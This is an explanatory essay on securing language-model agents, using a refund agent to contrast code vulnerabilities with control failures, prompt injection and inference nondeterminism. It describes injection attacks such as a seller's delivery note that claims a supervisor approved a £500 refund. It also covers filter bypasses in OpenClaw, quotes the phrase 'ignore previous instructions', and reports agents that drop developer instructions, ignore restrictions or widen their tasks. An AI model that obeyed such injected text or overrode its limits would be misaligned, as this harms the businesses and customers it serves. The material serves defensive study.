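# Controllability and vulnerability in language-model agents: securing software whose behaviour depends on context

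## What is a language-model agent, and where does its behaviour come from?

A language-model agent is software that carries out a task by repeatedly querying a large language model for the next action. The model replies in text, and ordinary code runs the action named in the text, adds the result to the model's input, and queries the model again. Programmers use agents to write and repair code, companies use them to answer customers, and economists have begun to use them for whole data analyses. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) dates the first coding agents to about 2023 and their wide use to early 2025. It cites an estimate that annualised spending on AI coding applications had reached $34 billion by September 2026.

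Engineers secure conventional software largely by finding and fixing flaws in its code. This works less well for agents, because no line of code specifies what an agent will do in a given case. Some engineers and researchers therefore think that controllability is the harder problem. Controllability is roughly how well the people responsible for an agent can keep it within its intended limits, whatever text it processes. Whether they are right depends on which parts of an agent are fixed and which part is produced anew at each step.

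Suppose an online retailer uses an agent to handle support tickets. The agent has four tools, which let it look up an order, search the refund policy, issue a refund, or hand the ticket to a person. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of automated graders for agents, lists eight duties for a refund agent. It must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item, confirm eligibility before moving money, refund exactly the authorised amount, and escalate when the customer is not eligible. It must also take the arguments of every tool call from the goal or an earlier result, and tell the customer only what those results support. The retailer includes all eight duties as sentences in the agent's instructions. A customer then submits a ticket saying that her kettle arrived cracked and asking for her money back.

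### From ticket to tool call

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The text the model receives at each step is called the context, and the program that assembles this text is called the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a harness by its control over what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state and when execution may stop.

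For the kettle, the harness puts together the retailer's instructions, descriptions of the four tools and the ticket, and sends the whole to the model. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model then picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, appends it to the input and computes a new distribution for the token after it. The probability of a whole action *a*, made up of tokens a₁ to aₙ, in a context *c* is therefore a product:

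P(a | c) = P(a₁ | c) × P(a₂ | c, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | c, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Every factor depends on the context. The model's parameters, which turn the context into numbers, stay the same from one customer to the next. If the refund call has probability 0.9 at some step and the handover to a person has probability 0.1, about one run in ten goes to a person, even with the same ticket and policy. Producing different outputs from the same input is called non-determinism. A developer can remove the random draw by having the software always take the most likely token. The output still depends on the context, because a different *c* yields different probabilities and may change which token is most likely.

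So far nothing has happened in the retailer's systems, since the model has only produced text. In an example from the software developer Simon Willison, the instructions tell the model to end its turn with a function call between two tags. The harness extracts the call, probably with a simple pattern search, and executes it. It then appends the function's output to the context and queries the model again. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that each new prompt in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, begins with an exact copy of the old one. Whatever the model has read or written can therefore still affect the next step. The loop normally ends when the model produces a message for the user and no tool call. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* also lists errors and a maximum number of turns among the usual exit conditions.

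A run's trajectory is its sequence of tool calls and results. In an uneventful run for the kettle refund, the agent looks up the order, searches the policy and issues the refund, with one call for each step. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into messages, calls that only read, and calls that change stored data. Only the refund changes stored data, but the two lookups before it supply most of the text from which the model produces the refund call.

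### Who writes the context

The retailer writes only part of what the model reads.

| Part of the context | In the refund agent | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The eight duties, the tone to take | The retailer's developers; the model's provider may add its own |
| Tool descriptions | What each tool does, which arguments it takes | The developers, or an outside firm that supplies a tool |
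| Request and conversation | The ticket and any earlier messages | The customer |
| Retrieved text | Policy pages, records of past cases | Whoever has maintained the knowledge base |
| Tool results | The order record, an error message | A program, often passing on text that a customer or seller typed |
| Earlier output | Replies and tool calls so far | The model |
| Memory | Notes from earlier tickets | Usually the model, drawing on what earlier customers wrote |

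The model retains nothing between runs. Gunsilius and colleagues explain that some harnesses provide memory by storing notes outside the model and putting them back into the context of a later run. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for the risks of such notes, includes a scenario in which an agent has recorded full refunds for lost parcels and then extends them to customers who signed for their goods. The notes may also have a privileged place in the context. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a harness whose opening instructions combine six modules, including memory and the developers' behavioural rules.

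Long conversations add another source of context. A model can take in only so many tokens at once, so when a Codex conversation passes a threshold, the harness replaces the history with a shorter list of items that summarises it, and the agent continues from that list.

Providers try to give these parts different weights. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, ranks root rules highest, followed by OpenAI's system messages, the developer's instructions and the user's instructions. Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. Application code attaches a role label to each message, but the model learns in training how much weight to give that label. OpenAI said in the spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect the spec.

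A model can give a piece of text too much authority or too little. The first error is familiar from prompt injection, where a model treats text in its data as an instruction. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a transcript of the second. A support agent loaded its role instructions, which included a script for retaining customers who ask for refunds. The agent wrote that the script's wording was typical of prompt injection and that it would ignore the script. It then opened a ticket asking a billing administrator to approve the $899 refund, which exceeded its own $500 limit. This probably served the customer better, but the agent had dropped an instruction from its developers because of how it was phrased.

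### What remains ordinary code

A conventional refund program would encode the policy as branches. It would refuse clearance items and anything delivered more than thirty days ago, send remaining cases priced above £200 to a supervisor, and pay the rest. A reviewer can read those branches before the program runs, and a tester can write a case for each, with extra ones at thirty and thirty-one days. The agent contains no such branches. Its thirty-day rule is a sentence on a policy page, and the rule's effect on a ticket depends on whether the search returned that page and on the probabilities the model computes from the page and everything else in the context.

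Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, describe this as a move from hand-written paths that engineers can verify in advance to a "program" synthesised at run time from natural language. They also make a stronger claim, that no general method can determine whether an agent will respect a set of permissions on every input. They derive this from Rice's theorem, a result about what algorithms can establish about other programs. The theorem also applies to conventional programs, so it does not distinguish agents from other software. Engineers still verify many conventional programs, because they can write the code in a form that makes verification feasible. The practical difference with an agent is that its model consists of billions of numbers, with no line that an engineer can read to check the thirty-day rule.

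All of this concerns the choice of action. The harness, tools and permissions are as fixed as any other software during a run. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simulated shop and a simulated airline for testing customer-service agents. Each tool is a Python function that always has the same effect on the same database. If the agent names a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, the function returns an error, regardless of what the model has read. But the booking function does not check the baggage allowances stated in the policy text. It accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters, so a correct charge depends on how the model applies the policy.

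The retailer has the same choice with its refund tool. It can write the function to reject any amount above the order total, so that the limit holds in every context, or it can state the limit in the instructions alone, in which case the limit holds only when the model's output stays within it.

A harness that is fixed during a run can still change between runs. Harnesses are released separately from models and much more often, and an update can change which tools exist, how the harness manages the context or when the loop stops. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) argues that a coding agent's behaviour can shift between two versions of its harness while the model stays the same.

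### The same request, three different actions

In the uneventful run, the order record shows a kettle delivered nine days ago for £54, the search returns the page on damaged goods, and the agent refunds £54. We can then change one item in the context while keeping the ticket, instructions, tools and model the same.

Suppose the customer had written two days earlier that she would be happy with a replacement if the shop had one. The agent now writes back to ask which she prefers, and no money moves. Or suppose the earlier message does not exist, but the policy search returns the page on clearance items, which excludes refunds. The agent refuses. Or the order lookup times out, and the agent, unable to confirm the amount, hands the ticket to a person. (It might also refund whatever sum the customer mentions. The instructions forbid that, but the model can still produce the call.)

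A sensible clerk would behave much the same way in the first case and the third. The refusal is a mistake, but it is hard to tell which component failed, because the page was genuine, the model applied what was written on it, and the refund tool never ran.

These runs are invented, but researchers have measured the same kind of effect while keeping the request identical. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a written policy, a request and, in most conditions, three similar past cases. In one request, an Airbnb guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after about ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved it in three of six attempts when it saw no past cases, in none of six when it saw three past cases marked as denied, and in all six when the same cases were marked as approved. Across 65 requests, switching the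 marks from denial to approval raised the approval rate by 39 percentage points. The largest Claude and GPT models did not follow the marks in this way, but the facts of the past cases still affected them. When the researchers removed the recorded decisions, approval rates across six Claude and GPT models were 13 to 41 points lower when the past cases had strong claims than when they had weak ones. Running out of hot water after ten minutes can seem a minor complaint compared with having no water at all. The researchers had selected requests that DeepSeek decided both ways, so the figures describe close calls and are a poor guide to ordinary support requests.

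The strongest models do better when the written criteria settle the matter. In *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) assembled 130 requests that lacked one required piece of evidence, and had the customer supply it as an unverified claim. In six of seven model settings, reviewers approved more often when the claim came in a separate message, after a scripted reply of "Noted.", than when the same claim was part of the request. The gap reached 43 points in one setting, and a replication reproduced it in four of the seven. GPT-6.1 Sol, tested separately, approved none of the 130 requests in any condition run on it. In the study of past cases, however, the facts of other customers' stays moved the same model's approval rate by 27 points with one set of cases and 41 with another. A more capable model may therefore resist an unverified claim about missing evidence and still be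 sensitive to context when the policy leaves room for judgement.

### Why buyers want behaviour that depends on context

Agents are meant for tasks that require judgement. OpenAI's guide recommends them for work that has resisted automation, and gives refund approval as its first example of a decision with too many exceptions for fixed rules. For other cases, the guide says a deterministic solution may be enough. A retailer whose refunds depend on only three conditions should write them in code.

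In banking, a checklist can be inadequate because the right action may depend on the details of the case. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests a bank's support agent that has to find its rules among 698 documents, an average of 18.6 of which are relevant to each task. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card, combined with its transaction history, require the agent to cancel it instead. Software that responded identically to every request to freeze a card would be easy to review, but it would handle this request incorrectly.

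Agents are attractive because they can handle that combination correctly even if nobody at the bank foresaw it. The same openness concerns Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), who count it in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* among the features that set agents apart from earlier machine-learning systems. An agent meets situations its designers did not anticipate, so it has to behave safely in those too. When the rules don't settle a case, another part of the context can influence the decision. *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark built on ambiguous retail policies, varied the persona in the agent's instructions and found that agents with a "direct" persona denied the most requests and those with a "very helpful" one the fewest, in all four models tested. The association was modest (0.19 on a scale where 1 is a perfect link). Still, a retailer that asks for a warmer tone may find that its agent refuses fewer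 refunds, even though the refund policy hasn't changed.

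## How does a control failure differ from a vulnerability?

A control failure occurs when an agent acts outside its intended limits, whether or not anyone exploited a flaw. For example, a warmer tone might lead a retailer's agent to refuse fewer refunds, and some of the extra refunds might break the retailer's policy. A security team would find this failure hard to record because no line of code is wrong, nobody has broken in, and there is nothing to patch. A vulnerability is a narrower concept, and most software security routines rely on that narrowness.

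### A flaw, a fix and a test

The CVE Program runs a public catalogue that gives software flaws shared identifiers. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Two weaknesses generally count as separate vulnerabilities if engineers can fix them independently. A weakness can receive an identifier before a fix exists, but in everyday use "vulnerability" implies that a fix is possible.

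OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that connects a language model to a user's shell, files, browser and messaging accounts, has had many such flaws. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes one in OpenClaw's connection to Nextcloud Talk, a chat service. The operator lists the people whose messages the agent should accept. OpenClaw accepted a message if either the sender's permanent account ID or their display name was on the list. Any user can change their display name, so if the list contained "alice", a stranger could rename himself alice and give the agent orders.

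The developers fixed this by deleting the comparison with the display name. They made the same repair for Telegram, where the existing tests had required matching by username. One test checked that a listed username let a message through. The developers renamed it and reversed the expected result, so it now fails if anyone restores the old behaviour. They also wrote a tool that replaces usernames in existing lists with numeric IDs, because legitimate users would otherwise have lost access.

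Fixes for vulnerabilities are often incomplete. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) reconstructs a case in which developers added a gate at two places where an agent framework loads tools but missed an equivalent place in a template file. The omission later received its own CVE identifier as a bypass of the original patch. The paper therefore distinguishes between blocking the reported attack and guaranteeing the underlying rule (here, that no tool loads without passing the gate). Even so, an engineer can list every place in the code that loads tools and check each one.

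### Why a model has no parameterised query

Prompt injection looks like a flaw of this sort, and many security engineers first understood it by analogy with SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. Suppose the retailer's website builds a query by pasting a customer's typing into a template:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE order_id = '…'`

A customer who types 4417 gets order 4417, but one who types `' OR '1'='1` gets every order in the database. The first quotation mark closes the value early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command.

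The remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a template with a placeholder, `WHERE order_id = ?`, and the database works out the structure of the command from the template alone. The customer's text arrives separately, as a value to compare with order numbers. No order has the number `' OR '1'='1`, so the query returns nothing. The developer doesn't have to anticipate malicious inputs, because no string in that position can become a command.

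A model has no stage at which the commands become fixed before the data arrives. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes this his main argument against the analogy with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. His example is a job candidate who hides a sentence asking for an interview in a CV that a recruiter's system will score. In the refund agent, a seller could type into an order's delivery note that a supervisor has approved a £500 refund. The harness places the note in the context along with the retailer's instructions, and the model computes its next token from all of it. The harness can put tags around the note, but the tags are also tokens, and the model has only learned to give them weight.

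Developers can detect suspicious text, train models to prefer instructions over data, and mark the data more clearly. David C thinks these measures are worth having but warns against products that promise to stop prompt injection altogether. A filter for the phrase "ignore previous instructions" fails because an attacker can rephrase it in endless ways. He thinks prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection. This is a judgement about how current models work, for which he offers no proof, and it doesn't limit how rare successful attacks could become. It does mean that developers can't treat the remaining risk as zero, and he advises against using a model at all in a system that can't tolerate that risk.

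David C prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a deputy is a program that uses its privileges to act for others, and it is confused when someone with fewer privileges gets it to misuse them. For example, a reporting service might be able to read every customer's records and print whatever anyone requests. Its developers can fix this by having it check the requester's permissions each time. An agent is harder to repair because the "request" may be a sentence in a delivery note, and neither the model nor the harness can reliably determine whose wishes a tool call carries out.

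Developers can still fix part of the old problem. If a logged-in employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries and the agent uses its own access to the personnel database, the developers can limit the agent to that employee's permissions. David C also recommends a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to the level of the party whose text it is processing. An agent would then have no refund tool while reading sellers' notes.

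### Instructions that the agent needs

Deleting every instruction that arrives in data would also break the agent. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe an agent asked to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and decides to summarise both. Text on a web page has changed its task, probably in a way the user wants. Tool descriptions also have to affect the agent's behaviour, because they explain how to use the tools. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this with programs that load new code while running, as web browsers do. Browsers track where each script came from and confine it, but agents have only weak versions of both protections.

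Companies have started to process such reports separately. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a reward programme for safety and abuse problems that may not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. A report that outside text can hijack an agent qualifies only if the behaviour can be reproduced at least half the time. Few conventional flaws, other than some that depend on timing, need such a threshold. The threshold excludes attacks that could matter in practice. If a dishonest seller writes ten delivery notes, each containing an injection that works one time in ten, the chance that at least one works is about 65%, assuming the attempts are independent.

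### Definitions of controllability

If nobody can guarantee what the model will do with a piece of text, the people responsible for the agent need another way to control it. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, call an AI system controllable if people can use explicit signals to reliably interrupt, override, redirect or constrain it while it runs. The system should also work normally when no signal arrives. For the refund agent, a supervisor should be able to halt a run before the agent sends the money, replace the agent's decision with her own, switch the case from a refund to a replacement, or forbid refunds above £100 for the rest of the day.

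Li and colleagues distinguish this from alignment, by which they mean training a model to follow human preferences and safety policies. Training can make a harmful refund unlikely, but it doesn't give the supervisor a way to stop one. In the researchers' tests, agents often acknowledged a restriction and carried on anyway. Li and colleagues also require control to persist. A £100 limit announced in the conversation may disappear when the harness replaces a long history with a summary, whereas a limit stored in the refund tool's settings will not.

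ISO/IEC's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) adds that the controller, which may be a person or another external agent, needs time to take over and interrupts the work by doing so. A supervisor who can stop every refund but needs twenty minutes to understand each case has limited control over an agent that handles hundreds of refunds an hour.

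In control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and automated chemical plants, the word has another meaning. A system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can steer it from any starting state to any target state. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied this to prompting. The starting state x₀ is a piece of text, the input is a prompt of at most *k* tokens, and the reachable set Rₖ(x₀) contains every output that some such prompt can produce. They call a model *k*-ε controllable on a dataset of starting texts and desired outputs *y* if

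Pr(y ∉ Rₖ(x₀)) ≤ ε

In words, the chance that no short prompt produces the desired output is at most ε. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) similarly defines a model as controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting prompt makes the model almost certain to produce it.

Bhargava and colleagues used automated search to find prompts that steer three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. By adding at most ten tokens, they could make a model predict the true next token of a Wikipedia passage at least 97% of the time. In some cases, four tokens or fewer turned one of the model's least likely next tokens into the most likely one. These are small models from 2023, and steering one token is much easier than steering a whole run, so the percentages are weak evidence about a current agent.

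*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, which required that a dialogue be able to reach every target value, such as a given level of formality, from every starting prompt. Models seldom passed, even on simple tasks, and the results depended heavily on the model and the task. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a computer search may find a strange string that produces a particular output even when ordinary requests fail to produce the output a user wants. A determined attacker could therefore easily steer an agent that its owner finds hard to steer.

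Their method treats the model as a black box and estimates from samples what it can do. Suppose there are *N* possible outcomes, and we want to have seen every outcome whose probability is at least *p*, with confidence 1 − δ. The required number of independent runs *m* is

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

Testing a refund agent that can pay, refuse or hand over takes 408 runs for 95% confidence with a cut-off of 1%, and 4,093 runs with a cut-off of 0.1%. The guarantee holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the sample, so it doesn't cover a customer who has found an unusual wording and uses it every time.

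In the control-theory sense, a model is highly controllable if text in its context can steer it towards almost any behaviour. The retailer's developers write some of that text, but so do customers, sellers and whoever maintains the policy pages, so they can all steer the model too. For the retailer, controllability has to mean that authorised people can direct the agent and that others mostly can't.

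### A working formula

The retailer can combine these ideas in one condition. Let *D* be the agent's operating domain, the stated range of tasks, inputs, tools and permissions. Let *A* be the set of acceptable trajectories and τ the trajectory of a run. Then the agent is controllable to level ε if, for every case *x* in *D*,

P(τ ∈ A | x) ≥ 1 − ε

A case here includes everything the agent will meet, such as the ticket, the order record and any signal from a supervisor. The four abilities that Li and colleagues list become conditions on *A*. For example, a trajectory is unacceptable if the agent issues a refund after a supervisor has stopped it. A trajectory is also unacceptable if the agent hands a simple case to a person for no reason, since otherwise an agent that did nothing would pass.

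The condition is demanding because it must hold for every case. An average failure rate over a month of tickets is much easier to estimate, and it is a suitable measure for accidents if the mix of tickets stays the same, but it can be badly misleading about attacks. Suppose one in 2,000 of a retailer's tickets contains a phrase that always produces an improper refund, and the agent handles all the others correctly. The average failure rate is 0.05%, but a customer who learns the phrase can get an improper refund every time.

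### The same refund can be right or wrong

The set *A* is hard to write down, because the acceptability of an action depends on what led to it. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, describe security as a relation between an action and its context. Deleting a file may be routine cleaning or sabotage, even if the tool call is identical. They propose four properties that every action has to satisfy:

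- **Task alignment:** the run as a whole serves an authorised objective. A refund agent that goes on to cancel the customer's other orders fails this.
- **Action alignment:** each action serves that objective. The agent has no reason to open a customer's complete payment history to refund one kettle.
- **Source authorization:** the instructions behind an action come from someone entitled to give them. A delivery note from a seller can report facts about a parcel but can't approve a refund.
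- **Data isolation:** information goes only where permissions allow. An agent that quotes one customer's address to another violates this even if the refund is correct.

Siu and colleagues give a more precise definition of indirect prompt injection, the kind that arrives in outside data. They count it as an attack only if an instruction from an unauthorised source leads to an action that doesn't serve the user's task. If a user asks a cooking agent to follow a recipe from a website, the website's instruction to bake at 350°F is harmless. A filter that checks only the text can't make this distinction, so it blocks useful instructions or lets bad ones through.

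However, the condition on sources in Siu and colleagues' formal definition has no effect. The formula allows an instruction from an unauthorised source whenever the resulting action serves the task, and it already requires every action to serve the task. Yet they class a recipe page's instruction to pay with a particular card as a violation of source authorization, even though the payment serves the shopping task. In the refund agent, a seller's note could change which card receives the £54, and the formula would allow this as long as the refund was due. A stricter version would check who had authority over each argument of the call, including the card.

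Applying the properties is harder still, because a checker would have to identify which parts of the context caused an action, trace where they came from and judge whether the action serves the user's purpose. Siu and colleagues treat these abilities as ideal functions that real defences can only approximate, for instance by using another language model as a judge, which can also be wrong.

Their framework includes failures without an attacker. For example, a cooking agent that has to buy ingredients sees that the recipe recommends a certain pan and adds one to the basket. The page contains no instruction to buy the pan, and no one has gained unauthorised access. The agent has widened its own task, and the user pays for a pan they didn't request.

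### A trusted part that works most of the time

The trusted computing base is the part of a system that has to work correctly for its security guarantees to hold, and security engineers try to keep it small. One classic component is the NX bit, a hardware marker on regions of memory. The processor never executes anything in a marked region, so an attacker who writes code there gains little. Christodorescu and colleagues ask the reader to imagine an NX bit that works only with some probability. If a guard denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, attackers will look for inputs that get past it, and they can do so systematically. Training a model never to do something produces this kind of guard.

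The permissions also change with the task. In another GitLab example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to comment that the work on issue 745 is done. The agent should be able only to open that issue and write in the comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires different permissions. By then the context contains text from the page, which a stranger may have written. Clearing the context would be safe but would discard useful work. For the kettle, the right permission is a refund of at most £54 to the original card, and nobody knows this until the ticket arrives. If a model derives the permission from the ticket, the trusted part is probabilistic again.

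Christodorescu and colleagues suspect that provable defences on such a base may be impossible. This matters only for guarantees that rely on the model, which a cap written into the refund function does not. But no function can look up whether the kettle really arrived cracked, so the retailer has to rely on the model or a person to judge that.

### Is an agent's behaviour undecidable?

Shi and colleagues use the halting problem, as well as Rice's theorem, to argue that no general method can verify an agent in advance. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops.

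No verifier can correctly classify every agent as safe or unsafe. For any program *M* and input *w*, an agent can be instructed to ignore everything else, simulate *M* on *w*, and delete the root directory if and only if *M* halts. The agent is unsafe exactly when *M* halts on *w*, so a verifier that classified every such agent correctly would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The proof requires an agent that can simulate any program for as long as necessary. A deployed refund agent has a maximum number of turns and a limited context, so it can produce only finitely many trajectories, and in principle someone could check them all. The turn limit doesn't bound a program that a coding agent starts and leaves running, so that case needs separate treatment. Like Rice's theorem, the result also concerns agents in general, so it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular one.

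An action that is hard to predict can sometimes still be blocked. An agent without a delete tool, or any other way to delete files, won't delete the root directory, whatever *M* does. Shi and colleagues reply that a check on one step can miss a harmful sequence whose early steps look innocent. Their reply is strongest when the harm lies in the purpose of a call. An agent with permission to read email can make the same call to the mail server to summarise a meeting or to collect password-reset links. When the harm is a single forbidden action, a check at that step is enough.

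The practical obstacle is the number of contexts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible tickets of 100 tokens, far too many to test. A conventional refund program also accepts an enormous number of tickets, but its code compares the delivery date with a thirty-day limit. Engineers can therefore write a proof that covers all possible orders in two cases, those inside the limit and those outside. They know of no comparable division for a large language model. Two tickets with the same facts may lead to different decisions because of a polite phrase, and the parameters don't indicate which phrases matter.

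Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, draw a similar conclusion from control theory. Safety requirements depend on the user, the task and the surroundings at run time, and no training procedure can list these in advance. They infer that retraining alone cannot certify behaviour that depends on context. They propose feedback, in which a controller measures a few relevant quantities during a run and corrects the system. Engineers made jet engines dependable in this way without a complete mathematical description of them. The analogy is encouraging, but engineers knew which quantities to measure in an engine, and nobody has an equally reliable way to measure whether a refund is deserved.

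### Agents also have ordinary flaws

Agents still need patching. Suwansathit and colleagues classified 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Only 11 (2.3%) concerned the agent's context window, while 121 concerned the gateway that connects OpenClaw's components, 119 the connections to messaging services, 77 the rules for which commands the agent may run, and 69 the dispatch of tool calls. Fixing most of these flaws is familiar work for a security team. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collects another 116 vulnerabilities from software that uses language models, as a benchmark for automated repair.

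Some of these flaws made the consequences of a bad tool call much worse. In one chain of flaws, a tool call could direct OpenClaw's gateway client to an attacker's server, and the client would send its access token when it connected. With the token, the attacker could rewrite the list of approved commands and then run anything on the user's machine. Three patches closed this route to a takeover, but they did not make the model less likely to produce the first call. Patching can therefore reduce the damage from a control failure without fixing its cause.

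The advisories also show that deterministic checks can be wrong. OpenClaw prohibited the `sort` command's `--compress-program` option, which can start another program. But `sort` also accepts shortened option names, so `--compress-prog` passed the check and had the same effect. A fixed rule can miss cases its author doesn't know about. Unlike a model's habits, though, this rule was at an identifiable place in the code, so the developers could correct it by expanding abbreviations before the comparison.

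The figure of 2.3% doesn't measure how much of the risk comes from the model, because people file advisories about things that a maintainer can change. Under the CVE Program's rules, the ability to bypass an inherently imperfect detection method generally doesn't count as a vulnerability, so a new phrase that defeats an injection filter would usually get no identifier. A thousand such phrases might not raise the number of advisories at all, although a single mistaken comparison in a messaging adapter can. The 470 advisories show that an agent's ordinary code needs a great deal of conventional security work, but we can't use them to determine whether the code or the model poses the larger risk.

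Advisories about context also mix vulnerabilities with control failures. OpenClaw lets one agent session send messages to another, and it used to store them in the same form as messages from the user. An attacker who influenced one session could therefore pass instructions to another as if they came from the user. The developers added a field that records each message's origin, and the harness now puts a short label in front of messages from other sessions. The missing record was a discrete flaw that the fix removed, but whether the model gives the label enough weight is still probabilistic.

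A discrete fix here means a change that prevents a failure in every context and preserves the function people need. Removing the refund tool would prevent all improper refunds, but it would not be a discrete fix because the retailer would no longer have a refund agent. A control failure can occur in any cell of the table below, but only the upper left cell contains a vulnerability in the strict sense.

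| | A discrete fix exists | No discrete fix is known |
|---|---|---|
| **An attacker is present** | A stranger takes the display name "alice" and gives OpenClaw orders. The developers match senders by permanent ID only. | A seller's delivery note persuades the agent that a cracked kettle qualifies for a refund when it doesn't. Developers can make this rarer and limit the sum at risk. |
| **No attacker is present** | The model enters £540 for a £54 kettle and the tool pays. The developers make the refund function reject any amount above the order total. | An agent that has to buy ingredients adds a pan, or a refund agent with a warmer tone approves claims it should refuse. Developers can adjust the instructions, test again and have people review doubtful cases. |

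## Why can the same request lead to different actions?

Suppose the retailer's agent approves a refund for a kettle when it should have refused. An engineer resubmits the same ticket to find out why, and this time the agent refuses. The random draw may have picked a different token, or the server may have rounded the model's arithmetic differently. The text around the ticket in the context may have been different. Somebody may also have updated the model, a tool or a policy page since the first run. The engineer has to find out which of these happened, because switching off the random draw won't undo an edit to a policy page.

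### The random draw

A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software that runs the model turns the scores into probabilities. Developers adjust this step with a number called the temperature, *T*. The software divides each score *z* by *T*, raises *e* to the result, and scales the values so that they add up to one:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose only two tokens matter at some step, one that begins a refund and one that begins a handover to a person, and the refund token scores 2.2 points higher.

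| Temperature | Probability of a refund | Probability of a handover |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.012 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. At 0.5 the likelier action has a 0.988 chance of being chosen, but a run contains many choices. If an agent makes twenty choices with those odds, it takes the likelier option every time in a little under 80% of runs.

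A developer can also keep the variety and make the random draws repeatable. The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a chosen value, called the seed, and the same seed produces the same sequence. The server has to tie that sequence to the individual request, as Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoRun*. Otherwise, a request may receive different numbers if its place in the server's queue changes.

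A temperature of zero makes the agent's choice consistent, but not necessarily correct. If the ticket in the example should go to a person, the agent chooses correctly in one run out of ten at a temperature of 1, and never at zero.

### Rounding and the other requests on the server

Setting the temperature to zero should make a model's output repeatable, but hosted models often still give different outputs for the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes an experiment that gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 responses included 80 different versions. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

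The differences start with rounding. Computers store the numbers in a model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. A machine that keeps three digits would add 1230 and 23.4, get 1253.4 and store 1250. It would then add another 23.4, get 1273.4 and store 1270. If it had added the two small numbers first, it would have stored 46.8, and then 1230 + 46.8 = 1276.8, which rounds to 1280. The total therefore depends on the order of addition. Thinking Machines obtained 102 different sums by adding the same eight numbers in different orders.

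A model's scores come from enormous numbers of such additions, so we need to explain why their order would change. Thinking Machines ran one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same graphics processor (GPU), and the results were identical to the last bit. The test did not show the variation that many engineers attribute to hundreds of parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order.

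The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the GPU's programs, called kernels, divide the work according to the batch's size. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four values, *a* to *d*, and two processors. When the row is alone, the processors share it and compute (a + b) + (c + d). When four rows arrive together, each processor takes whole rows and computes ((a + b) + c) + d. The two orders can round differently, so one customer's result can depend on how many others are using the server at that moment, even though no text passes between their requests.

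Such a difference is tiny and usually has no effect on the output, but it matters when two tokens nearly tie. Suppose that when the kettle ticket runs alone, the refund token scores 7.34 and the handover token 7.31. In a larger batch, rounding shifts each score by 0.02, to 7.32 and 7.33 respectively. At temperature zero, the agent switches from a refund to a handover. At a temperature of 1, the same shift lowers the probability of a refund only from 50.7% to 49.8%. In general, if rounding moves no score by more than ε, the two leading tokens can swap places only when the gap between them is at most 2ε.

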